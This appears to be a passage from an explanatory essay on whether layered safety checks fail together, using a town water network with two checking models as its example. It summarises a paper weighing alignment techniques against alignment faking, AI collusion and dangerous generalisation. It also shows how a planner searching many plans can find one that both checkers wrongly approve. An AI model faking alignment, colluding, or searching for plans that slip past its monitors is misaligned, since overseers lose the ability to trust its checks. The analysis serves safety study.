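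Suppose half of all attempts have the new background, and the models fail independently for any given background. By Littlewood and Miller's formula, both models then fail in 56 per cent of attempts, whereas multiplying their average failure rates gives 51 per cent. If half of the attempts have the new shape instead, both figures are about 30 per cent. The same two models' failures can therefore be correlated under one shift and nearly independent under another. The town could not determine which shift it will face from a single correlation measured under familiar conditions.

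The calculation assumes independence within each condition, which could be wrong if some starting positions are hard for both models.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers who try to make AI systems safe also rely on several layers of protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether those layers would fail under the same conditions.

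Dung and Mai compare seven techniques. Three fit easily into current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a network's internal activity, and iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, and it could check other AIs' actions.

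For each technique, they judge whether seven conditions could defeat it:

- developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety
- capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it
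- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways

Both learning from AI ratings and supervision by a weaker system are vulnerable to the same six conditions, which are all of those considered except cost. Learning from human ratings is vulnerable to five of these six, but not to collusion, because it involves no second AI. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Among the techniques that aren't too expensive, debate and representation engineering complement each other best, because they share only dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although it isn't yet clear whether debate works in practice.

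Dung and Mai compare arguments without measuring any failures, and they call the comparison "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some of their judgements are inconsistent within the paper. They list iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their summary table, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

A list of shared conditions also isn't enough to calculate the probability of joint failure, which depends on how likely each condition is. Suppose three techniques each fail with probability 0.1. If half of each technique's failures come from one condition that makes all three fail, the probability that they fail together is about 5 per cent, 50 times what it would be if they failed independently. If that condition causes only a hundredth of the failures, the probability is about 0.2 per cent, but the table would look the same.

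### Choosing a second check for the water network

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to separately built world models as well as to programs, because it requires only that some situations are harder than others. The measured ratios don't carry over in the same way, because they come from short programs with exact right answers, whereas a world model predicts probabilities and may be slightly wrong everywhere. None of these experiments measured how often two world models both predict that a dangerous plan is safe.

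The evidence for the differences that the town could introduce is uneven:

| Difference | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Knight and Leveson | Shared failures on ten times as many inputs as expected, but a large gain |
| Programming language | Ron and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues | Little or moderate benefit |
| AI model that writes the code | Nogueira and colleagues | The largest benefit of the three differences tested |
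| World-model design | Maes and colleagues | Failure rates rose together under one change but not another |
| Training data or physical assumptions | No direct test in these studies | Unknown |
| Type of sensor | No direct test in these studies | Unknown |

Giving the second model different data should help when wrong data are the main danger. Suppose two models each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and half of that chance comes from errors in a pipe survey that both use. The chance that both are wrong is then about 0.5 per cent, so adding the second model only halves the risk. If the models failed independently, it would cut the risk a hundredfold. A separate survey would remove this shared cause, which would remain if a second team programmed the model from the old survey.

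A similar argument supports combining a physical simulator with a learned model, since a simulator that conserves water can't predict that water will appear from nowhere. But engineers often fill the gaps in their records with simulated data. If the learned model was trained on the simulator's output, it may repeat the simulator's errors.

Accidents provide better evidence that similar sensors fail together than that any particular difference prevents it. Two frozen angle-of-attack sensors outvoted a working one because they were the same kind and in the same conditions. A flow meter that works on a different principle, has its own power supply and sits at another site shares fewer causes of failure with the station's pressure gauge. The two could still share a technician, a data link or an error in the pipe map used to convert flow into pressure.

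The planner can also undermine a pair of independent models by finding a plan that both wrongly approve. Suppose each model wrongly approves 1 plan in 1,000, independently of the other. If the planner searches a million plans for one that both models approve, there is a 63 per cent chance that both wrongly approve at least one. The town could use the second model only to check the final plan. But if the planner keeps submitting new plans until one passes, it is searching against both models again.

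Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. If the town tried to measure independence instead of assuming it, it would need 3 million clean days to support a limit of 1 in a million, which is more than 8,000 years of real operation.

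A weaker claim needs less evidence. Engineers could collect dangerous plans that the first model approved and submit them to the second. If it rejects all 300 in a representative sample, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses at most 1 per cent of the first model's mistakes. If the first model misses a danger on 1 day in 1,000, both models then miss the same danger on at most 1 day in 100,000. To justify the 1/n² figure, the second model would have to reject every plan in a sample of about 3,000.

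Knight and Leveson could identify failures because they had a reference program they trusted. The water network has no such reference, so the engineers would have to confirm that each plan was dangerous by testing it on real pipes or a sufficiently similar test rig.
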